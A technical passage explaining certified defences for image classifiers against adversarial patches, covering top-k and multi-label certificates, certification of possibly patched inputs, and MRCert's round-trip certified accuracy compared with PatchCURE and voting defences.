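The available tests give little evidence of how hard it would be to lift five chosen rival labels at once. Levine and Feizi tested their strip-voting defence with an attack on the first label alone, using 500 CIFAR-10 images and trying 80 random patch positions per image with 150 adjustment steps at each. Because votes change in jumps and give the attacker no gradient to follow, the attack lowered the true label's average score instead. Accuracy stayed above the certified level, as the guarantee requires, and well above that of an undefended network.

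### What else can appear on the list

A k-certificate allows any wrong label to rank first unless k is 1. For example, a herb identification app that lists a toxic plant first and the correct herb second still satisfies the guarantee for k = 2.

The attacker may also be able to choose the other labels in the top k. Suppose all 224 strips vote "marmot" and a 32-pixel patch touches 50 of them. "Marmot" keeps 174 votes and provably stays first. No other label has any votes from the untouched strips, so the attacker can divide the 50 touched votes among four labels of its choice and fill places two to five.

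If the attacker can choose the touched votes freely, no vote count can keep the harmful label out of the top five in this setting. The attacker gives that label all 50 touched votes. Any label that ranks above it needs at least 50 clean votes, and at most three labels can have that many, because there are only 174 clean votes. The harmful label therefore comes fourth or higher.

A defender can still prove something useful about a particular harmful label h. It can never outrank the true label y₀ if, in every region,

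a(y₀) > a(h) + t

This is another pairwise comparison, and it is exact because only one competing label matters. A herb app could require this test for every toxic plant among its labels, in addition to a top-k certificate for the right herb.

A certificate's usefulness also depends on how many entries people see. The marmot photo's certificate for k = 11 doesn't help in an app that shows only four results.

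### Photos with several true labels

Under the proposal by Zhou and colleagues to test each true label separately, the labels have to share the votes, which weakens the guarantee.

Suppose "keyboard" and "mouse" each have 112 votes, and a 32-pixel patch touches 50 "keyboard" strips. "Keyboard" keeps 62 votes, and the attacker can give a wrong label at most 50, so both true labels stay in the top two. If there is a third true label, "monitor", and the votes split almost equally among the three, a patch can leave one true label with 24 votes. The other two true labels then rank above it, and the attacker can lift two wrong labels above it as well, so the photo is certified only for k = 5.

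Sometimes one correct label is enough, for example when a shopper wants any of the objects in the photo. The tie cost can cover this weaker requirement, though the proposal doesn't. For each region, the defender takes the true label with the most clean votes and counts only wrong labels as rivals. In the three-way example, the true labels keep 174 votes in total, so at least one keeps 58 or more. No wrong label can get more than 50, so the first label on the list is always correct.

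### Certifying an image that may already carry a patch

A working system receives an image z, which may be patched, and has neither the clean image x nor the true label.

Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, handle this with a symmetry argument. Their defence labels every pixel by a vote over partly hidden copies of the image. If z differs from x only inside one patch region, then x differs from z only inside the same region, so if z is in A(x), x is in A(z). A recovery certificate for z covers every image in A(z), including the unknown x, so the two must get the same label. The argument doesn't work for certified detection, which would require running the check on both images.

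The paper deals with single labels, but the same symmetry gives two guarantees for ranked lists. Suppose the received image has 150 votes for "beaver", 60 for "marmot" and 14 for "otter", and a patch can touch 50 strips.

- If a label on the list passes CostCert's test for z and some k, that label was also in the top k for the clean image. Here "beaver" passes for k = 2, because even if it loses 50 votes, only "marmot" can catch up. It was therefore in the clean image's top two.
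- The defender can list every label that might have ranked first on the clean image. A label y belongs on this list if, for some region, a(y) + t is at least as large as every other label's clean votes. If 50 of the "beaver" votes came from a patch, "beaver" had at least 100 votes on the clean image and "marmot" at most 110. "Otter" had at most 64. The clean image's first label was therefore "beaver" or "marmot", and a list with both is certain to include it.

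These guarantees concern how the classifier would have ranked the labels for the clean image, and that ranking may be wrong. If the classifier mistakes a marmot in a clean image for a beaver, it can return "beaver" with a valid certificate. The guarantees do not hold if the received image already contains two patches.

An attacker may still use a patch to make the certificate fail. To estimate how often certificates still hold under attack, Yatsura and colleagues propose certifying clean test images against two patches, one for the possible attack and one for the change from the attacked image back to the clean one. If N patches can each affect T of the K votes, a unanimous vote is safe when K ≥ 2NT + 1. In a small demonstration on ADE20K, a set of everyday scenes, they certified 42% of pixels against two patches that each cover 0.1% of the image.

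### MRCert

Zhou and colleagues prove that PatchCleanser's certificate fails whenever a patch changes the network's answer on a certified image. The true label is unknown at deployment, so the check compares the network's label for every masked view with its label for the full image. Suppose a clean marmot photo is certified and a patch makes the network answer "toaster". One of the masks hides the patch, and the network labels that view "marmot". The two labels don't match, so the certificate fails.

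Their own defence, MRCert, uses more masks when the input appears to be patched:

1. If all views with two masks get the same label as the full image, return that label. Certify it if all views with three masks agree too.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose view keeps its label whichever two further masks the defender adds, and return that label. Certify it if some mask's view keeps its label under any three further masks.
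3. If no single mask works, look for a pair of masks whose view keeps its label under any two further masks. Return that label without a certificate.
4. If this fails too, return the network's label for the full image, also without a certificate.

In step 2, the first mask can hide the existing patch. The further masks account for a second patch, because some of a patched image's neighbours in A(z) have two patches. If a clean image gets the same label under every combination of four masks, the image and all its patched versions receive certificates. Zhou and colleagues call such an image round-trip certified.

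MRCert was tested on one patched version of each of 500 random ImageNet photos. With 16-pixel patches, the undefended network labelled 14.6% correctly. Among the photos it got wrong, MRCert returned and certified the true label for 35.1% (its adversarial certified accuracy), compared with 0% for PatchCURE. The network would misclassify some of these photos even without a patch, so 35.1% understates how often MRCert repairs a successful attack. With 32-pixel patches, the undefended network got every photo wrong, and MRCert certified the true label for 24.8%.

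These results depend on one attack, whereas round-trip certified accuracy holds for any single patch of the stated size. For clean ImageNet photos, the guaranteed figures are:

| Patch width (pixels) | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | CrossCert's voting defence | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
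| 16 | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 | CrossCert's voting defence | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| 32 | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert certifies fewer clean photos than PatchCURE because it needs agreement under three masks instead of two. It beats voting in round-trip accuracy by 8.2 points for the smaller patch and 3.5 for the larger one. On CIFAR-10 with 32-pixel patches, voting is ahead by 0.4 points. On ImageNet, MRCert's clean accuracy is about 10 points higher than voting's, so fewer wrong labels could carry a certificate.

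MRCert certifies only the first label. In these tests, neither PatchCURE nor the voting defence could certify any photo against two patches of 48 pixels or more, as a round-trip certificate at that size requires. A ranked list could do better in principle. Two 48-pixel patches touch 132 of the 224 strips, so a unanimous photo keeps 92 votes for its true label. Lifting two rivals to 92 votes each would take 184 votes, and the attacker controls only 132. The photo would so stay certified for k = 2 even after an attack with one 48-pixel patch, although Zhou and colleagues haven't tested CostCert on patched inputs.
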